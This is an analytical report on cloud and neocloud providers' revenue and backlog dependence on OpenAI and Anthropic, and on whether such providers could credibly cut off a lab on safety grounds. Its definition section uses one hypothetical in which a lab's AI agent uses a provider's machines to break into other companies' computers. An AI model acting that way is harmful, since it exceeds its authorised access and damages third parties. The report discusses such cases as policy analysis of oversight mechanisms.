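# Cloud providers' revenue dependence on a few frontier AI labs, and whether they could refuse service on safety grounds

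## How AI labs rent computing power and what a provider could withhold

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the leading ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, own few of the machines they use to train and run those models. They rent capacity from compute providers, firms that rent out AI chips and the data centres that house them. The labs now spend so much that a few of them account for a large share of some providers' current revenue and of the revenue several providers expect in the coming years.

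Compute providers matter for AI safety because some policy proposals rely on them to act as a check on the labs. A provider could in principle switch off a dangerous system that it hosts, but it is less clear that it would do so if it depended on the lab for revenue.

### Why labs rent

Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex* (2026), Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, more than 600 times as much. An amended filing of 10 November put Anthropic's total commitments at about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing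 and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. OpenAI has published less, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

One reason labs rent computing power is that a site big enough to train a frontier model takes years to build. It needs land, a grid connection, substations and cooling before any chips can run. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that both labs are looking for existing sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt projects are under construction. Anthropic's demand for compute has also grown quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure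 at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The other big reason labs rent is credit. Anthropic held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but that is roughly a seventh of what it has since promised to spend. The same review gives its bond rating as BB+, one notch below investment grade, so lenders want a more creditworthy company in the deal. For instance, The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* (2026) reports that Google acted as guarantor for a data centre in Louisiana. When a lab rents, the provider borrows the money and carries the buildings on its balance sheet, and lenders advance the money on the strength of the lab's promise to pay.

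Anthropic is changing this arrangement somewhat with a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. Outside partners supply the property and power and run the site day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. The aim is to rely less on suppliers that also compete with it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). Somebody else still owns the building and could in theory deny Anthropic access, but the owner is less likely to be a cloud company with its own AI model.

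### Who rents out the capacity

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run large general clouds that sell computing, storage and software to many kinds of businesses. AI labs are an enormous group of customers, but one among many. The providers have nonetheless built some sites around a single tenant. S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025) describes an $11 billion Amazon facility in Indiana dedicated to a joint project with Anthropic, and a gigawatt-scale site in Abilene, Texas, that is part of Stargate, the building programme Oracle shares with OpenAI and the investor SoftBank. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the filing that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares in the spring of 2026, and Amazon about $5 billion.

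Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The best known is CoreWeave, and others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. They have no other large business, such as office software or online retail, to support them, and they usually carry heavy debt. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion and operating income of $207 million, but net interest costs of $846 million.

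SpaceX, the rocket company, is a different kind of provider because its AI subsidiary built the Colossus data centres to train its own Grok models. In May 2026 SpaceX began renting part of that capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, while it continued training Grok 5 at the second Colossus site, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Unlike a neocloud, SpaceX could use the chips itself if Anthropic left.

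### The life of one contract

In a hypothetical contract, a lab agrees to rent a cluster of chips for $100 million a month over five years, or $6 billion in total, and the provider has a year to build the cluster.

AI labs often reserve computing capacity long before they need it. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). These contracts are commonly take-or-pay, so the customer pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. If our lab needs only 70 per cent of its cluster in some month, it still owes the full $100 million. Anthropic has similar commitments. Regardless of usage, it must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, about $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Zinner notes that it can leave those agreements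 only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It can also drop any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. These exit terms do not settle when a provider may stop service.

The SpaceX agreements are much easier to cancel. Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion under them by 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

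Then the provider has to pay for chips and buildings that earn nothing yet. Part of the money can come from the lab as a prepayment for the service. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. Most of the rest is debt. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that the company would fund most of the spending still needed for its signed contracts with loans "matched to specific customer contracts" (Asianet Newsable, *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity*). In the invented case, suppose the lab prepays $600 million, which the provider credits against the lab's bills at $10 million a month, and the provider borrows $3 billion.

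Contracted computing power may never be delivered. Anthropic put $213.8 billion of its commitments in a separate class because they depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or because someone has a right to terminate them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) note in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027. A provider cannot switch off capacity it has not built yet, so a large contract may give it very little to withhold today.

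The provider starts to recognise revenue, or record it as earned, only once the cluster is running. It then does so month by month as it supplies the service, regardless of when the customer pays. Revenue that is under contract but not yet earned is called backlog. The closest accounting measure is "remaining performance obligations". Companies calculate these figures slightly differently. Microsoft's figure includes money that customers have paid in advance, while CoreWeave's backlog consists of its remaining performance obligations plus other amounts it expects to earn under signed contracts. The difference between the two measures can be small. At the end of June, CoreWeave's remaining performance obligations were $103.7 billion, according to Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026), and its backlog was about $104 billion.

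If the provider in the example repays its loan evenly over the five years, the contract looks like this, in billions of dollars and leaving interest aside:

| Moment | Revenue earned from the lab so far | Backlog from the lab | Loan outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Delivery, a year later | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| After one year of service | 1.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| After two years of service | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
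| End of the contract | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |

Customer concentration is the share of a company's revenue or backlog that comes from its largest customers, and the two measures can differ widely. Suppose a provider with $4 billion of backlog from other customers signs a $6 billion contract with a new customer, an AI lab. The lab then makes up 60 per cent of the provider's backlog but none of its revenue. If the lab brings in $1.2 billion during the first year of service and other customers bring in $1.8 billion, the lab supplies 40 per cent of that year's revenue. Backlog can also take years to become revenue. A Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives reports that Oracle expected to earn 10 per cent of its $523 billion backlog within a year and another 30 per cent in the following two years, leaving 60 per cent more than three years away.

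When the contract term ends, the provider can rent the capacity to another customer. By then it has usually paid down the debt on the chips, so the later rent is worth more to it. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* reports that CoreWeave's finance chief described this cycle to analysts. A provider that ends a contract early has to rent out the capacity again with part of the loan still unpaid. In the invented case, $1.8 billion would remain unpaid after two years.

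### What counts as a cut-off on safety grounds

In a cut-off on safety grounds, a compute provider suspends or terminates computing capacity that a lab already uses, because the lab's AI systems have caused harm or may cause it. For example, a provider might cut off a lab after the lab's AI agent uses the provider's machines to break into other companies' computers. The cut-off may be a week's pause or a permanent end to the contract.

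Several other things a provider can do look similar, and news reports easily run them together.

A provider could well stop serving a lab that has not paid, since a take-or-pay clause obliges the lab to pay for computing power whether or not it uses it, but does not ensure that the lab has the money. Stopping service for this reason is a creditor's remedy, and is not evidence of how the provider would treat a dangerous lab that pays on time.

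Providers may also want the capacity for themselves. In May 2026, Elon Musk said that the short lease to Anthropic was SpaceX's idea and that SpaceX "might need it back", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. In November, after an unconfirmed claim in a note that the deal would end by mid-2027, he wrote that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). If a provider took capacity back for its own use, the lab would lose its machines as it would in a safety cut-off, but it could not prevent the loss by behaving more safely.

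Declining to sell a lab more capacity is milder, because everything the lab already runs keeps running. Anthropic has reportedly struggled to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as they come to see it as a rival (RTTNews, *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars*, 2026). A lack of new capacity could still do considerable harm to a lab growing as fast as Anthropic.

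A cloud company can also refuse to resell a lab's model. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that Anthropic made 47 per cent of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through the marketplaces of Amazon and Google. A provider might delist a model it thinks is unsafe, and the lab would lose sales. But the lab would keep its chips and could go on training its next model, or sell the delisted one directly.

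A cloud company can have mixed motives for refusing service. If it competes with a lab, it might cite safety when it mainly wants the lab out of the market, and an outsider would struggle to tell. The definition depends on the company's actual reason, even if it gives a different one publicly.

Even a provider that cut off a lab's capacity might not stop the training run it objected to, because the lab could move the run elsewhere and slow down other work. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and has software that spreads work across chips from several suppliers. It spent less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and internal use. Training is harder to move than the work of answering users, because a large training run needs thousands of closely linked chips in one place, while answering users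 can be split among many smaller sites. The provider of a lab's biggest clusters therefore has more leverage than its share of the bill suggests.

### The argument

The case against relying on such providers has three premises.

1. Some compute providers depend on one or two labs for a large part of their revenue or backlog.
2. A threat to stop service can change a lab's conduct only if the lab believes it.
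3. Carrying out the threat would cost a dependent provider more than it would gain.

A threat is credible when the other side believes it because carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest when the time came. If the premises hold, a provider that depends on a lab's revenue cannot credibly threaten to cut the lab off on safety grounds, and a lab that understands this can ignore the threat. This applies only to dependent providers, so a lab that rents from five companies might still have to take a threat from the least dependent one seriously.

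Every premise is open to dispute. A provider's dependence on a lab looks very different when measured by backlog than by current revenue, as the invented contract shows, and Amazon or Microsoft would survive the loss of a lab that a neocloud might not. The lab depends on the provider too. It might give in to a threat even if it thinks the provider is unlikely to carry it out, if losing its main cluster would be ruinous. A provider can also cut off service without threatening to first, so a cut-off could happen even where a threat would have failed.

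The premise about cost is probably the most sensitive to changing conditions. Intrator claimed in November that CoreWeave had ten times as much qualified demand as available capacity through the end of 2027. He was promoting his company to investors, but if demand is even half what he claimed, a provider could rent a departing lab's chips to other customers fairly quickly and lose much less than the remaining backlog. But the provider's lenders advanced money on one particular customer's promise to pay, and a replacement might pay less or have weaker credit. The benefit of cutting off a lab is even harder to value, because it is mostly avoided harm, much of which would have fallen on people other than the provider.

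## How much contracted future revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

The first premise of that argument, that some providers depend on one or two labs, can be partly checked from financial disclosures. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each publish a backlog of contracted future revenue, but they seldom break it down by customer. Outsiders estimate the labs' shares from reports of single contracts, remarks to investors and, since October 2026, Anthropic's prospectus. They estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a little under half of the backlog at Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. The estimate for Google is lower and less certain.

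### Oracle

Oracle's backlog was $455 billion in September 2025, $523 billion that December, $553 billion in March 2026 and $638 billion in June. Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion in its results of 10 September 2026. Its next results are due in December.

Oracle's largest known contract, with OpenAI, is worth roughly $300 billion over about five years. That averages about $60 billion a year, or two-thirds of the $90 billion in total revenue that Oracle expects for the year to May 2027.

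Jefferies, an investment bank, has put OpenAI's share of the backlog at 58 per cent. The Information, a technology news site, put it at 54 per cent in May 2026. The $300 billion contract is 57 per cent of the December backlog and 54 per cent of the March one, so both estimates are probably based on that contract and differ mainly in which backlog they divide it by.

The same calculation gives 45 per cent for September 2026. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI may have signed more contracts since. Oracle's backlog grew by $111 billion between March and September, and if all of that came from OpenAI, OpenAI's share would be 62 per cent. The true share could also be slightly lower, because OpenAI has already used some of what it ordered. If it had used $20 billion, the share would be 42 per cent. It can't have used much more than that, since Oracle's whole cloud infrastructure business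 took in only $7.4 billion in the quarter to August.

Most of this revenue is years away. If the proportions Oracle gave in December 2025 still hold, about $66 billion of the $664 billion will come in the first year, $199 billion over the next two and nearly $400 billion later. Even the first-year amount is more than double the infrastructure business's current annualized revenue, though some of the backlog is for software and other services. Deliveries are speeding up. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 AI chips to customers between the end of May and its September results, and almost three times as much capacity as in the previous quarter.

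Most of OpenAI's contract is for machines that Oracle has not yet delivered and so could not switch off today. Oracle still has to pay for them in advance. In the quarter to August it sold $20 billion of new shares, on top of its borrowing, to help fund construction. It is therefore exposed to OpenAI well before it records OpenAI's payments as revenue.

### Microsoft

Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of its $625 billion backlog at the end of 2025, or about $281 billion. Most of that came from a single commitment OpenAI made in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

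Microsoft's figures for June 2026 give a less direct indication of OpenAI's share. The backlog had reached $678 billion, up from $368 billion a year earlier, and Microsoft said it had grown 25 per cent excluding OpenAI. If none of the $368 billion came from OpenAI, other customers' contracts would have grown to $460 billion, leaving $218 billion, or 32 per cent of the backlog, for OpenAI.

That is too low, because OpenAI was already a large Azure customer in June 2025. Its contracts at that time must be subtracted from the $368 billion before applying the 25 per cent growth. A reasonable guess is that they were worth $40 billion. OpenAI's $281 billion at the end of 2025 included about $31 billion beyond the new $250 billion commitment, and the leaked accounts of its payments to Microsoft suggest that it had used up another $8 billion or $9 billion over the previous six months. On this guess,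 other customers' contracts grew from $328 billion to $410 billion, which leaves OpenAI with $268 billion, or 40 per cent of the total. For its share to have stayed at 45 per cent, OpenAI would have needed about $70 billion under contract in June 2025.

Microsoft's backlog then barely changed. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) puts it at $677 billion at the end of September, 73 per cent more than a year earlier. Azure's revenue from all customers was $33.2 billion that quarter, so OpenAI cannot have used much of its remaining commitment. Unless OpenAI signed a new contract, it still accounts for a little under 40 per cent of the backlog, or about $260 billion.

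The 25 per cent growth in Microsoft's backlog excludes OpenAI but not Anthropic, which signed its own contract with Microsoft in November 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) found a minimum commitment of $31.4 billion to Microsoft in a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. If the June backlog included all of that, contracts with customers other than the two labs grew by about 15 per cent.

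Anthropic has since raised its minimum to $44.9 billion, about 7 per cent of Microsoft's backlog, though some of the increase may have come after September. OpenAI and Anthropic together make up roughly 45 per cent of the backlog, the share OpenAI alone had nine months earlier.

### Amazon and Google

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a backlog of roughly $578 billion at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), a post for the markets newsletter Second Order. Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion is about 19 per cent of that.

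Amazon also serves OpenAI. The two companies announced a $38 billion contract in November 2025 and expanded it by $100 billion in February 2026. If the full $138 billion is still outstanding, OpenAI accounts for about 24 per cent of the AWS backlog, and OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 43 per cent. The Anthropic figure is more certain because it comes from a securities filing rather than an announcement.

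Anthropic's share of Google's backlog is harder to estimate because the available figures come from different dates. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported a cloud backlog of somewhat more than $460 billion for the end of March 2026. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is now $121.3 billion, or about 26 per cent of that. The true share is lower if the backlog has grown since then, as the other clouds' backlogs did; at $600 billion, for instance, it would be 20 per cent. These shares do not include OpenAI, which has also bought capacity from Google.

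Press reports have put Anthropic's commitment to Google much higher, at about $200 billion, which would be 43 per cent of the March backlog. The gap probably comes from computing power that Anthropic expects to buy but has not committed a fixed sum to. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), Anthropic estimates that it will pay another $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 for capacity on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. Some of that money will go to providers other than Google. Including all of it would bring the total to about $246 billion to $271 billion, so counting only part of it would give a figure like $200 billion.

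The guaranteed minimum is the better measure of what Google can rely on. The higher figure may be closer to what Google hopes to earn, and that hope could also affect how it treats a customer.

### Anthropic's commitments by supplier

Anthropic's prospectus also shows how quickly these contracts change. The table compares figures, in billions of dollars, from the draft Reuters saw in September and the 2 November amendment. The November figures come from Sean and from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

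| Supplier | September draft | November amendment | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | about 161 | Equipment leases |
| Google | at least 111.1 | at least 121.3 | Minimum spending to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | Ceiling, largely cancellable |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | at least 110.0 | Minimum spending to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | at least 31.4 | at least 44.9 | Minimum spending to mid-2033 |
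| AMD | more than 20 | more than 20 | Expected spending, no fixed sum |

As take-or-pay commitments, the minimums are fairly hard promises. The SpaceX figure is only a limit, and Anthropic could end up paying far less.

Newspapers have often added the two kinds together. Reuters' total of $518 billion is the sum of the September column, including the SpaceX ceiling and the AMD estimate. Reuters also reported that about 80 per cent of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which is the share left after removing SpaceX and AMD. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives "at least $389.9 billion" for Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That figure matches the three clouds' minimums in the October filing plus the entire SpaceX ceiling, so "at least" is too strong. MarketWatch combined the two kinds in a similar way to reach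 $807 billion, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against reading that figure as a fixed liability.

Anthropic's own total of $900.9 billion is larger than any of these. It covers leases as well as cloud contracts, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes that much of the spending extends through 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) says the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment, which is about what the additional TPU capacity and the AMD deal would cost together.

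Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, or 31 per cent of all its commitments. The rest is mainly for leased chips, data centres and smaller providers. The big clouds' backlogs don't include that remainder, so they are a poor guide to how far a company like Broadcom, or the owner of a single leased building, depends on Anthropic.

### How backlog can mislead

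A backlog combines revenue due next month with revenue due in ten years. Anthropic's minimums with Google and Amazon are similar in size, but the Google contract is almost three years shorter. Sean calculates an average of $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. By this measure, Google has 50% more at stake each year than Amazon. A provider focused mainly on revenue over the next few years will care less about a lab than the lab's share of its backlog suggests.

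Backlog also measures revenue, not profit. If a contract ended before the provider had built the capacity, the provider would lose the revenue but avoid some of the cost of chips, buildings and power. The loss would be much worse if the provider had already paid for them.

Providers can also deliver capacity late. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, according to Sean. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that if its suppliers lose their financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Any of those would shrink the backlog even if neither side wanted to leave the contract.

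The biggest doubt is probably whether the labs can pay. Anthropic looks able to for the next year or so. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). At the end of September it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit. It then sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October.

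The later payments look harder to cover. About half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). After the first year's $70.7 billion, that leaves about $380 billion to pay over a little more than three years, or roughly $117 billion a year. This is well above Anthropic's present revenue, and Anthropic also has salaries and other costs to cover. Revenue would only have to grow by about half to reach $117 billion, and it grew by that much between the second and third quarters of 2026. But that growth may not last, and Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's own backlog was only about $10.8 billion in June.

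OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it has not published a prospectus and may not list its shares until next year or later. Its known commitments to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon come to about $688 billion, roughly 20 times its total costs in 2025. If OpenAI's sales fell short of its plans, these providers might have to accept smaller payments or a longer schedule.

Some of the money also comes from the suppliers. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion of financing, in instalments tied to computing-capacity milestones. Google, Microsoft and Broadcom were among the companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public one. A provider that funds its customer makes its backlog safer for a while, but it could lose both the contract and the investment if the customer fails.

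These points suggest that backlog overstates dependence, but it may also understate it. A growing lab may spend far more than its contracted minimum. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 because its long-term contracts did not cover demand. Such purchases can bring a provider a lot of revenue while appearing in its backlog only briefly. Cloud companies also earn usage-based fees when they resell Anthropic's models.

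Renegotiation has so far made Anthropic's contracts larger. Its minimum commitment to Google rose twice between the September draft and the November amendment, and its Microsoft minimum rose by more than 40 per cent. A customer that keeps enlarging its orders is worth more to a provider than its current contract, so the provider would have more to lose by angering it.

A cloud provider's stake in a lab can be worth more than its contract with that lab. Hindustan Times cites a Bloomberg calculation that Amazon owns roughly 9 per cent of Anthropic. The share price when trading began on 19 November valued Anthropic at about $2.01 trillion, so a 9 per cent stake would be worth about $180 billion, or somewhat less after dilution by the new shares. That is more than the minimum Anthropic has committed to spend with AWS over ten years, and none of it appears in the AWS backlog.

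Finally, a provider's backlog can depend on a lab that is not its direct customer. When Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud and uses them to serve OpenAI, the neocloud records Microsoft as its customer. Microsoft is more creditworthy than OpenAI, but the neocloud's revenue still depends partly on OpenAI's demand. Adding Microsoft's backlog to the neocloud's would also count some of that demand twice.

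I would put more weight on the labs' rough share of a backlog than on the exact dollar amount.

### The four clouds together

The Information has estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of a combined cloud backlog of $2 trillion, or about $1 trillion. The contracts described above total about $974 billion, but the combined backlog has since grown to nearly $2.4 trillion, so the labs' share is closer to two-fifths. It would be higher if Google's contract with OpenAI and Anthropic's additional TPU purchases were included, and lower if Google's backlog has grown since March.

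The table gives the position in November 2026, using the latest backlog available for each company, in billions of dollars.

| Provider | Backlog and date | From OpenAI | From Anthropic | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 664 (August 2026) | about 300, reported contract value | none known | about 45% |
| Microsoft | 677 (September 2026) | about 260, inferred | 44.9 minimum | about 45% |
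| Amazon | about 578 (September 2026) | 138, announced | 110.0 minimum | about 43% |
| Google | over 460 (March 2026) | amount unknown | 121.3 minimum | about 26%, Anthropic only |
| All four | about 2,380 (mixed dates) | about 698 | about 276 | about 41% |

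## How much current revenue comes from a few AI customers

If a customer left, a cloud provider would immediately lose its current revenue from that customer but still have to pay for the chips, the building and the loan. Backlog doesn't measure this immediate loss because it covers revenue the provider expects to earn over many years.

Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast in November after a developer fell behind on a data centre. The forecast went from between $5.15 billion and $5.35 billion to between $5.05 billion and $5.15 billion, a drop of about $150 million at the midpoint. The one affected customer agreed to a later schedule, so the contract kept its full value and CoreWeave's backlog didn't change.

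The table shows how much three providers earned from their largest known AI customers in the September 2026 quarter, in billions of dollars.

| Provider | Revenue | Largest known AI customer | Its share of revenue | Its payments | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 3.66 | unnamed | 30% | 1.10 | −0.71 |
| SpaceX | 14.58 | reportedly Anthropic | 34.5% | 5.03 | 4.4 |
| Microsoft | 92.3 | OpenAI | about 11% | 10.0 | 36.6 |

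If each company had lost those payments, saved nothing on costs and found no replacement, Microsoft would still have made more than $26 billion, ignoring tax. SpaceX would have made a small loss, and CoreWeave's loss would have more than doubled.

### CoreWeave and Nebius

According to the prospectus for CoreWeave's March 2025 share listing, Microsoft provided about 62 per cent of the company's 2024 revenue, or roughly $1.2 billion out of $1.9 billion.

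The quarterly filings since then identify customers by letter instead of name. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the figures. One customer supplied 70 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Its share for the whole year was probably about two-thirds, since it would have been 64 per cent even if that customer had supplied only half of the last quarter's revenue.

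In the September 2026 quarter, "Customer B" accounted for 30 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue and "Customer A" for 24 per cent. No other customer reached 10 per cent, the level at which CoreWeave has to list it. A year earlier, the customer labelled A accounted for 67 per cent. CoreWeave warns that a letter may stand for a different company from one period to the next, so Sean does not conclude that one customer's share fell from 67 to 24 per cent.

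In dollars, though, Customer A's payments have been fairly steady. They came to about $915 million in the September 2025 quarter, an average of $930 million a quarter in the first half of 2026, and $880 million in the third quarter. That pattern would fit a customer paying a fixed monthly price for capacity that CoreWeave finished delivering long ago. My best guess is that Customer A was Microsoft throughout, and that its share fell because CoreWeave's total revenue nearly tripled.

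Customer B paid about $530 million a quarter in the first half of 2026 and $1.1 billion in the third quarter. CNA (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among CoreWeave's customers, and Customer B could be any of these except Microsoft. Meta also develops AI models, but it pays for them out of a huge advertising business, so if Customer B is Meta, the 30 per cent is weak evidence that CoreWeave depends on OpenAI or Anthropic.

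Some of the chips that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave may also serve OpenAI. Press reports in 2023 linked Microsoft's first large CoreWeave contract to OpenAI's need for more computing power, but neither Microsoft nor CoreWeave has published how much of the rented capacity OpenAI uses. If Microsoft is Customer A and a third of what it rents runs OpenAI's work, then 8 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue would depend on OpenAI's demand, on top of whatever OpenAI pays CoreWeave directly.

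That 8 per cent would give CoreWeave very little leverage over OpenAI. To cut off OpenAI's use of the machines, CoreWeave would have to switch off machines that Microsoft rents, breaking a contract with a customer that had done nothing wrong. Microsoft could then move OpenAI's work to other machines.

CoreWeave's *Disciplined Growth at Scale Drives Record Third Quarter Revenue and Expanding Margins* (2026) puts the backlog at $132.5 billion at the end of September, up from about $104 billion three months earlier. Customers added about $32 billion of contracts during the quarter, allowing for the revenue CoreWeave earned in that time. The release lists OpenAI among the existing customers that bought more, but gives no amounts.

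The most recent breakdown of the backlog is a year old. CoreWeave told investors in November 2025 that no customer accounted for more than 35 per cent of it, down from 85 per cent at the start of that year (Alpha Spread, 2025). Customers with investment-grade credit ratings accounted for more than 60 per cent. By then OpenAI had signed contracts worth up to about $22.4 billion and Meta one worth up to about $14.2 billion. If CoreWeave had delivered none of that yet, OpenAI and Meta would make up about 28 per cent of the present backlog. Microsoft, Anthropic and later orders account for an unknown part of the rest.

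Each customer's share of CoreWeave's revenue could shift again within months. The company expects annualized revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion by the end of 2026, up from less than $15 billion in the September quarter, and one big new cluster could change how its customers rank by revenue.

Nebius, a smaller neocloud, got 33 per cent of its revenue in the same quarter from its largest customer, according to Sean. Its filing doesn't name the customer either. Nebius's best-known contracts are with Microsoft and Meta, so this customer, too, may not be a frontier lab.

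### SpaceX

SpaceX became dependent on one AI customer in about five months. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) gives its revenue as $7.81 billion in the June quarter and $14.58 billion in the September quarter. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) reports that "Customer B" supplied 19.5 per cent of revenue in the June quarter and 34.5 per cent in the September quarter. That customer's payments therefore rose from about $1.5 billion to $5.0 billion, and the increase made up just over half of SpaceX's revenue growth between the two quarters.

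The filing does not name Anthropic, which Bloomberg identified through one person with knowledge of the matter. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not reply, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026).

The amounts support Bloomberg's report that Customer B is Anthropic. In its prospectus, which Willison quotes, SpaceX named Anthropic as a customer that would pay $1.25 billion a month. Later contracts raise this to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Customer B paid an average of $1.7 billion a month in the September quarter, which is plausible for a contract partway through that increase. Its total for the quarter also matches the $5 billion of short-term capacity that Anthropic bought, although Anthropic did not name the seller.

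In the press article *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, Udinmwen (2026) makes the stronger claim that rent from these two customers is more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Google reportedly pays $920 million a month. Three months at that rate would be 19 per cent of the September quarter's revenue, and adding Anthropic's 34.5 per cent brings the total to 53 per cent.

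But Google almost certainly paid less than that. SpaceX listed only one other customer above 10 per cent, "Customer A", at 16.6 per cent or $2.4 billion, and Customer A probably isn't Google. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) gives the AI division's revenue as $7.56 billion. After Customer B's payments, that leaves $2.5 billion for Google, the smaller AI developer Reflection AI, subscriptions to Grok, and the social network X. A year earlier, before it rented capacity to Anthropic or Google, the division earned about $800 million. If Grok and X still earn that much, Google and Reflection AI together paid at most $1.7 billion.

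Infobae suggests that Customer A could be the US government's agencies taken together, but that doesn't fit well either. The agencies supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. At that share, they would have spent $1.1 billion in the September quarter of that year, and their spending would have had to more than double from there for them to be Customer A.

If Customer A is not Google, Google's share was below 10 per cent, and the two customers' rent came to less than 45 per cent of SpaceX's revenue. The "more than half" figure may be based on the whole AI division, which brought in 52 per cent of revenue but includes Grok and X.

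The claim could still become true soon. At the full contract rates, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter and Google would pay $2.8 billion. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same, the two would supply between 56 and 60 per cent of its total revenue, with about 45 per cent coming from Anthropic alone. These shares may not last long, since either side can end the Anthropic agreements at short notice from early 2027.

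Elon Musk has played down the risk by pointing to SpaceX's income from rocket launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service. He has a point, because even without Customer B, SpaceX would have had $9.5 billion in revenue that quarter, up from $5.6 billion a year earlier.

### What Microsoft earns from AI

Reports about Microsoft's AI business often conflate the Azure growth that Microsoft attributes to AI, OpenAI's spending on Azure, and sales of AI models to other customers.

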